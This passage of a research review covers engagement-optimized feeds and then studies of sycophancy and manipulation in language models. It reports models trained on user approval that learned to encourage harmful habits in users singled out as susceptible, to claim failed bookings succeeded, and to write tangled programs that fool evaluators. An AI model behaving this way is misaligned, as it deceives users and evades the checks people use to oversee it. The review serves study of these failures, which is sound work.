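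Some employees thought the change rewarded anger. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019 another note relayed complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

Press accounts of this often focused on the angry emoji, as in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). Anger did count for five points, but so did "love" and "haha", and the extra weight for emoji began in 2017, before Mosseri's announcement. Facebook replied that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares. It also defended the goal of improving people's experience, and Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes,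 blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that it attributed partisan division to older causes.

The memo on clicks doesn't show what MSI caused, because an upsetting story may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. The parties had strong views about what was happening to their posts but no comparison group, and they had a reason to blame the platform for their own negative campaigns.

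Facebook's later changes are better evidence. The company cut the value of the angry emoji to 1.5 points and, in autumn 2020, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active. If that is right, the points for anger had been making the feed worse without increasing engagement. Another internal document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, announces a month-long test of three changes in countries at high risk of violence. One change removes part of the credit MSI gave for resharing, as a possible way to reduce inflammatory content.

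### Ranking by survey answers

A platform could instead ask users which posts they value and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from each person's pool of about 20. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's algorithm had chosen, and they made readers happier.

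But the selection reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side. It also cut hostility toward the reader's own party while leaving hostility toward the opposing party about the same. Readers evidently dislike seeing their own party insulted more than seeing the other party insulted. As with the woman and her brother, one person's approval doesn't account for the effects on other people.

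Breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side sharply reduced hostility without pushing people further toward their own side's posts. The simulation probably understates what a platform could do, because each pool held only about 20 tweets and half of those had been selected for engagement. A user who would welcome civil posts from opponents may have had none to choose from. But nobody used the new feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

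Documents released by Cameron and colleagues include Facebook's launch of a ranking change called "Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which aimed to promote political posts worth users' time. The published description doesn't report results for users. As the name implies, a platform that wants to use surveys still has to rely on behavior, because people rate only a tiny fraction of what they see. A model has to predict the missing ratings, as a reward model does, and the platform then optimizes the feed for those predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, using a small amount of extra data to learn which kinds of content people consume on impulse, like chips, and which they value on reflection, like salad.

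### When everyone would rather leave

Some experiments test the effect of giving up a platform altogether, rather than of changing how it ranks posts. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 and again during the 2020 US election. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report that the 2018 deactivation reduced political polarization. Participants who deactivated in 2020 reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues summarize such experiments as finding that people who stop using social media don't seem less happy, and that some seem happier.

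Yet people demand substantial payments to stop using social media. They might be like the guest with the chips, or they might value news and contact with friends for reasons that a happiness survey doesn't capture. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that people also stay because they would be worse off leaving while everyone else remains.

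The researchers offered more than 1,000 American college students real money in three situations. First, they asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. Then they asked the same question on the assumption that the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much users would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants deactivate together.

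| Average value per active user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others do | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone, including themselves, leave the platform. Brookings (2026) reports that the average amount people would pay for this on TikTok rises to $43 when students who didn't use it are included.

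The averages imply that TikTok is a trap for its users. The typical user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it, but would be another $55 worse off if they left alone, so it makes sense to stay. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying.

These users need not be acting on impulse. A clear-headed student with all the facts would still choose to keep the account, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a clear-headed person leaves a platform that does them more harm than good. Even users' considered approval could therefore mislead a system that asked each of them separately.

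Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone use by repeating the experiment with maps apps, which have little effect on people who don't have them. Users still valued the apps' existence highly. A bigger uncertainty is that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to deactivate may be unusually tired of social media. Participants also thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely would pay more for it, so this doubt probably made the estimate too small.

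### Experiments that change the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. Other Meta experiments that reduced reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources or removed political ads also found no such effects. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's commentary on these studies, points out that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. The popular idea of a filter bubble would predict the opposite.

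Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off was the wrong way to test its effects. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also measure the effect of turning the algorithm on.

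Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of users who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views.

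Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other. Wellbeing didn't change significantly either, even though the algorithmic feed was more engaging. Dissatisfaction with life rose by 0.03 standard deviations when people switched to the algorithmic feed and by 0.01 when they switched away from it, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

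The researchers think turning the algorithm on and turning it off had different effects because people who gained the algorithm began following conservative activists. Someone who later turns it off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. This explanation is plausible, but only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. They had chosen it themselves and may differ from other users in ways that age, education and similar variables don't capture.

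In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They then reordered people's feeds with a browser extension. Seeing less of this content for ten days reduced affective polarization by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

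Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another inserted news from sources across the political spectrum. The effects of the five feeds taken together were small:

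| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gap in feelings toward the two parties | 1.5 points smaller out of 100 |
| Users' reported experiences | Worse by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | Down 0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

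The study had ten main outcomes, so a significant result for polarization could be due to chance, though all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

Users' ratings would have been a poor guide to which of these feeds reduced polarization. The feed with added news was one of the two that reduced it significantly, but people reported worse experiences with it. The feed that demoted insults and outrage reduced polarization about as much without significantly worsening reported experience. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* provides further evidence that the trade-off may be avoidable. In that experiment on a live platform, an algorithm that gave less weight to politically extreme users reduced divisive content without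 making people enjoy the platform less.

Researchers who changed X's feed for reasons other than keeping people on the site still increased the time users spent there, which suggests that X's algorithm had not found the feed that maximizes that time. Experiments on today's feeds may therefore reveal little about the effects of much stronger optimization for engagement.

### Do recommenders make people easier to please?

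A simulated recommender learned to polarize its users because polarized users clicked more. To show that a real system does the same, researchers would need evidence that its recommendations change what people want, that the changed users then engage more, and that the algorithm favored those recommendations because of this later increase in engagement.

The X experiment is good evidence that recommendations can change people. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed followed different accounts, and by the end their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. They also engaged more, but not necessarily because their tastes had changed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so they may have been more engaging to anyone. The experiment also doesn't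 show why the algorithm promoted conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences, in which case the shift in opinion might have nothing to do with making users easier to please.

Later research on YouTube, reviewed by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had thought that recommendations led them there step by step. Experiments published by Liu and colleagues in 2025 found that short-term exposure to recommendations designed to create a filter bubble had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution that such studies use a simulated platform, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

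The results from YouTube and X conflict less than they seem to. The X experiment found no effect on polarization either. It did change opinions about events in the news, but these are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party someone has supported for years. The X study also lasted seven weeks, whereas a brief experiment can't detect a change that builds up gradually or depends on whom people choose to follow.

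A direct test would compare two versions of a recommender, one trained only on immediate clicks and the other also on clicks months later. If the second version changed users' tastes more, and then got more clicks from the users it had changed, that would be strong evidence of the pattern in the simulation. This test would need the company's cooperation, because an outside researcher with a browser extension could reorder a feed but couldn't retrain the platform's system.

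## Tracing sycophancy through language-model training

A few developers publish their language models' training data along with a copy of the model from each stage of training, which lets outsiders study the training more directly. Researchers can use these copies, called checkpoints, to test the common explanation that assistants flatter because training passes on people's preference for flattering answers.

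### The standard account

The main source of this explanation is a 2023 study in which Anthropic tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument, poem or maths solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also backed down from correct answers when the user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

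Developers had used human feedback to train all five models, so the researchers looked for the cause of the sycophancy in that feedback. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer in each pair people had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, even with the other features held fixed. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

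The researchers also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each one and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The human raters also weren't allowed to look anything up.

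Optimizing against the reward model had mixed results. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback and to repeat users' mistakes about poets. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' errors. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers thought pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had probably contributed. They added that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it, and Claude 2's had not.

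### Three models, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that later papers repeated the explanation without testing the earlier stages of training. They tested every major checkpoint of three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). After SFT, each model goes through preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close variant. DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then get a final round of reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

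The researchers used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer about maths or medicine to a wrong one after the answer is disputed, sometimes with invented citations. In the Perez benchmark, users describe themselves and their opinions and then ask for the model's view. A model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, including emotional validation, reluctance to give direct guidance, and acceptance of the user's framing.

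| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
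| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest change in personal advice came with SFT. When people asked open-ended advice questions, the base models validated their feelings in 37 to 47% of coherent answers, and the SFT models in 65 to 84%. Human advice-givers did so 19% of the time.

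The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training because much of each score was already present in the base model. On the Perez questions, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

The ELEPHANT scores also average only four of the benchmark's seven measures of advice and framing. One omitted measure is how often the model avoids giving direct guidance to people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised this rate by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 points in Tülu 3. If all seven measures count equally, Tülu 3's small decrease becomes a small increase, and preference training raises sycophancy in five of nine comparisons. But the average change is still less than 2 points for each model, so the main finding for this benchmark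 still holds.

A single stage can also push two kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. Between pre-training and SFT, SmolLM3 was mid-trained on worked examples of reasoning. During this stage, its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 96%, while the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell from 66% to 25%. SFT then raised that rate to 53%. Sycophancy may therefore have more than one cause.

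The largest late increase is hard to attribute to either SFT or preference training, because it came in the final round of reinforcement learning, when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, says that in this round the reasoning version of the model received rewards from an AI judge for ordinary chat, as well as rewards for checkable answers. Such a judge could reintroduce something like approval in a stage that seems to be about getting answers right.

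### Looking for sycophancy in the data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify which training examples were responsible for the sycophancy. They showed each model a user's opinion and question, followed by either an answer that agreed with the user or one that didn't, and recorded the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers. The average difference between the two cases gives a direction associated with agreement. To test whether this direction affected the models' answers, they added it to each model's activity as it answered 20 new prompts. An AI judge's sycophancy rating rose by 26 points on a 100-point scale for SmolLM3 and 20 for Tülu 3, but by less than 1 for OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

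SFT examples and preference examples had broadly similar average scores. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. The researchers conclude that the models got most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of maths word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who wants to weigh his cows, whose solution does not obviously flatter anyone. The researchers found that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", and that pushing a model hard along the direction made it answer "Agree" even when agreeing with the user meant answering "Disagree". The direction seems to capture a cheerful, affirmative style at least as much as deference to the user.

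Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because the model learns from text differently in each. *Olmo 3* reports that training an early reasoning model to imitate a stronger model's answers lowered its average score on tests of ability from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those same answers to a much weaker model's raised its score to 72.9. What the model learned depended on the contrast between the answers, so a small set of comparisons can have a large effect. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher on the agreement direction than the rejected ones. Preference training therefore pushed the models toward whatever the direction measures, even though the benchmarks often showed no increase in sycophancy.

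### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

If an assistant tells the woman whose brother returned her car late that waiting three hours must have been annoying, ELEPHANT could count this as validation, even though it is a reasonable thing to say. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant accepts a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

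Their method uses an AI grader that labels each of the user's claims, for example as valid, contested, false, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. The grader then rates the response's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and uses both to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. On 299 examples, it matched the majority view of three human annotators 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged an answer that the humans had accepted, so its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high.

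The Meta team applied the grader to three sets of human choices. The gap in agreeableness is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The gap in inappropriate agreement is calculated the same way.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap in agreeableness | Gap in inappropriate agreement | Gap in agreeableness on invalid moral claims |
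|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that the request was theirs | +10.6 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +2.0 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +0.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless. With valid factual claims, for instance, the gap in agreeableness was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a sensible rater would want the assistant to agree with such claims. The researchers point out that a model could still learn from this data that agreement is rewarded in general.

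The results for invalid moral claims are more worrying. Chatbot Arena users strongly favored the more agreeable answer to these claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues expected shared misconceptions to matter most when people judge replies to their own questions, as Arena users did. The Arena result fits that expectation, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's instructions may encourage annotators to think about values.

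The gaps in inappropriate agreement look small partly because most pairs of answers don't differ in whether they agree inappropriately. In HH-RLHF, exactly one of the two answers did so in 15.2% of comparisons. In such pairs, people chose the inappropriately agreeing answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. By the amplification formula discussed earlier, a 58% preference could raise agreement with a false claim from 40% to about 56%, given the same optimization pressure as in the muscle example. This assumes that the reward model attributes people's choices to the agreement itself and not, say, to a warmer tone. The Meta researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so their data don't show how much sycophancy would result.

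Results for smaller subsets of the data also call for some caution, because the three AI graders differed in how often they flagged inappropriate agreement. Ratings from all three showed that people preferred the more agreeable answer on average in each dataset, but one grader flagged 31% of the answers and another flagged 42% of the same answers.

### Judges and user profiles

Sycophancy can also enter training without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for attractive values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

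The researchers then trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to score well with AI judges that used these rubrics. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasized the value and another its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on the opposites 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Models trained with a neutral rubric did so 37.9% of the time, so about a third of the gap came from the opposite rubrics making models less sycophantic. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew throughout training.

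The team had searched for values likely to cause problems. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. So a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but the result doesn't show that rubrics usually do.

Their largest average effect involved no further training. They tested 14 existing models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into unwarranted agreement, each written in the voice of an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced the rate, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

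The increase is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the messages were written to suit the invented people, whose traits are also more obvious than those of real users. But looking only at training stages would miss this effect, since a model can flatter more once it has a description of the person it is talking to, even though its weights haven't changed. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% in Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that range may be an artifact, because another Claude model wrote the messages, but the range is much bigger than the average effect of adding a profile.

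### How far the studies disagree

Anthropic's study and a newer one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues both examined the HH-RLHF dataset and found that people modestly favored agreement, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. The newer study adds that much of the agreement was warranted. Anthropic's study had already controlled for truthfulness, so a preference for correct answers doesn't fully explain its result.

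Yang and colleagues differ more on timing, but the 2023 study had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning. Neither newer paper repeats that study's training of a large commercial assistant. Yang's team used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the Meta team trained only one, smaller model. The papers also define sycophancy differently. Much of the agreement that the Perez and ELEPHANT benchmarks measured during SFT might be appropriate by Meta's standard, because those benchmarks don't assess whether the user deserved it.

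A more serious problem for the claim that preferences aren't to blame is that most of the preferences used to train these open models are not human votes. *Olmo 3* describes pairs in which the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Some of SmolLM3's pairs have the same source, and one part of OLMo 3's preference data is labeled only as judged by a language model. Part of Tülu 3's data comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. Training a model to prefer a capable system's answers to a weak one's is weak evidence of what would happen if it were trained on thumbs-up votes from millions of users. Yang's team showed that this kind of preference training adds little sycophancy on average, which leaves the case against human approval mostly untested.

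### Approval by an earlier route

Human approval may have influenced these models before preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable portion of the SFT data came from leading commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training. If human raters had taught a commercial assistant to open every reply with praise, a small model trained to imitate those replies would pick up the habit during SFT, and anyone testing its checkpoints would attribute the habit to SFT.

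Even the base models may not be a clean starting point. OLMo 3's base model had already gone through mid-training on data that included the Tülu 3 SFT examples, rewritten as plain text, and reasoning written by Google's Gemini. SmolLM3's jump in agreement with opinions also followed training on reasoning written by other models. It is less clear whether anyone selected the SFT examples for their appeal to readers, which would be a second way for approval to influence the models.

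OpenAssistant, a collection with answers written by volunteers, scored below the average training example on the agreement direction in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, scored above average in both. This difference may mean that assistants passed on a habit they learned from raters, but it could also arise if the direction mostly detects a chatbot's cheerful style.

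Yang and colleagues looked for the original human preference in votes on replies to Reddit posts. The reply Reddit users preferred scored higher on the agreement direction in only about 52% of pairs, which suggests human votes push only weakly toward agreement. However, people wrote all of those replies, and most voters were bystanders who were not being flattered themselves.

Researchers could separate the two routes by training one copy of a base model on answers written by people and another on a preference-trained assistant's answers to the same questions. If the second copy became much more sycophantic, human approval would account for more of the sycophancy than a comparison of checkpoints suggests. It would also mean that a developer who stopped collecting ratings but kept training on another assistant's answers could still end up with a sycophantic model.

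## Experiments that train models on user approval

Comparing checkpoints can show when sycophancy appears, but not how much of it comes from training on approval. Researchers can isolate that effect by choosing the reward themselves and then testing what the model does to get it. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used models much weaker than today's assistants.

### Training on simulated users

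In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. They put it in four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could please the user.

| Conversation | Why a bad answer could earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
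| Booking a trip or event | The booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and give higher ratings afterwards | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The question hints at the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

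Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice conversations, where GPT-4o-mini did both. To imitate a thumbs-up button, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. Training made replies like the positive examples more likely and those like the negative ones less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

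The bad behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

None of this required a long-term plan. Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist was worthwhile only over three or more steps, but these conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm. Their models mostly exploited preferences and blind spots that the simulated users already had. Sustained attempts to change what people want remain a prediction of the mathematical models.

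### Singling out susceptible users

Not everyone who describes a harmful habit wants to be encouraged in it, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy-style chats into two groups. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. The model also saw notes that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

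Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of others.

The amplification formula discussed earlier helps explain this because it applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the reply that earns the most approval from that user doesn't depend on how rare such users are. Their rarity only means the model has fewer examples to learn from, and the way the researchers chose examples may have made up for that. A group that makes up 2% of conversations but gives unusually high ratings could supply up to about a third of the top-rated sixteenth. Real thumbs-up data could be skewed similarly if a few enthusiastic users press the button much more often than everyone else.

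The model could learn to target susceptible users even when its notes on them didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the notes for the two groups differed only in favorite color, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest.

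Ordinary testing could easily miss behavior this selective. The trained models scored about the same as before on most tests of sycophancy and toxicity, including sycophancy tests from Anthropic's 2023 study. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the scores didn't change at all. Comparisons of checkpoints could miss the behavior too, because a benchmark written for a generic user may not contain the cue that triggers it.

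### What filtering and safety training fixed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-style chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. One of the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF, may have helped little because people's choices in it lean slightly toward agreement, but the other, PKU SafeRLHF, didn't seem to help much more.

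Filtering the training data worked better. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the bad behavior, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly the best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

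In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often let this through, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive. Users can also discover a false confirmation more easily. The idea behind hindsight feedback is that someone who rated the assistant after arriving at the hotel would punish the lie. But someone who had been talked out of the trip might never find out that the tool had failed.

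Reading the model's reasoning didn't plainly expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its motives before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They had not trained the model on written reasoning, and the prompt pushed it hard to find deep motives, so these explanations may not reflect what produced the advice.

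### How much the simulated users matter

The weakest part of the experiment is its simulated users. The researchers instructed a language model to play people who reward bad advice, which makes it less surprising that training on their ratings produced bad advice. They also made the booking tool fail consistently, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, so an honest assistant could do little except report the failure.

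Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. They also argue that, given the result for 2% of users, it matters less whether the average user is realistic, since a small minority who reward harmful replies would be enough for manipulation to emerge.

This is a good answer to the complaint that most people aren't so easily led. It is less convincing about how clearly real feedback would separate the two groups. A real person encouraged to gamble might press thumbs-up on Monday and thumbs-down on Friday, or never press anything, and an assistant may know little about them. The experiment shows what training does when a recognizable group consistently rewards bad advice. Researchers would need data from real users to find out how often that happens.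 Williams and colleagues thought that collecting it through repeated deployment would be very costly and might be unethical in these situations.

### Convincing people who are trying to be accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did test real people, though on less sensitive tasks. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers asked people to judge whether each output was correct, without telling them whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

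Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions, and 10 students who could program in Python judged programs. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason not to approve an answer just because they liked it.

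The training rewards came from sources other than these people's judgments. One reading model learned from a reward model based on earlier evaluations by people who had no time limit, and another from a reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests.

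| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely did. In the first case, people misjudged more than half of the trained model's answers. They must also have rejected more correct answers than before, because their errors rose much more than their approval. The training therefore seems to have made the answers harder to judge, as well as more persuasive.

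After training, incorrect programs tended to be more tangled, with fewer clearly separated parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on running tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. The models trained on reading tasks became better at inventing convincing evidence and at sticking to one side of an argument.

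The flawed reward appears to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Careless evaluation is an unlikely explanation, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The people in this study had little time and no help from another AI, and the models had about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might solve these problems correctly without misleading anyone. The same difficulty could return on problems hard enough that the model still makes mistakes and people find them even harder to spot.

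### Optimizing for real users

More recently, Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict real users' heart reactions, then compared its predictions with the actual rate of hearts after ten earlier updates to the assistant. The correlation was 0.95, so a developer can predict fairly well before release which version will get more hearts. They still advised against using the score alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

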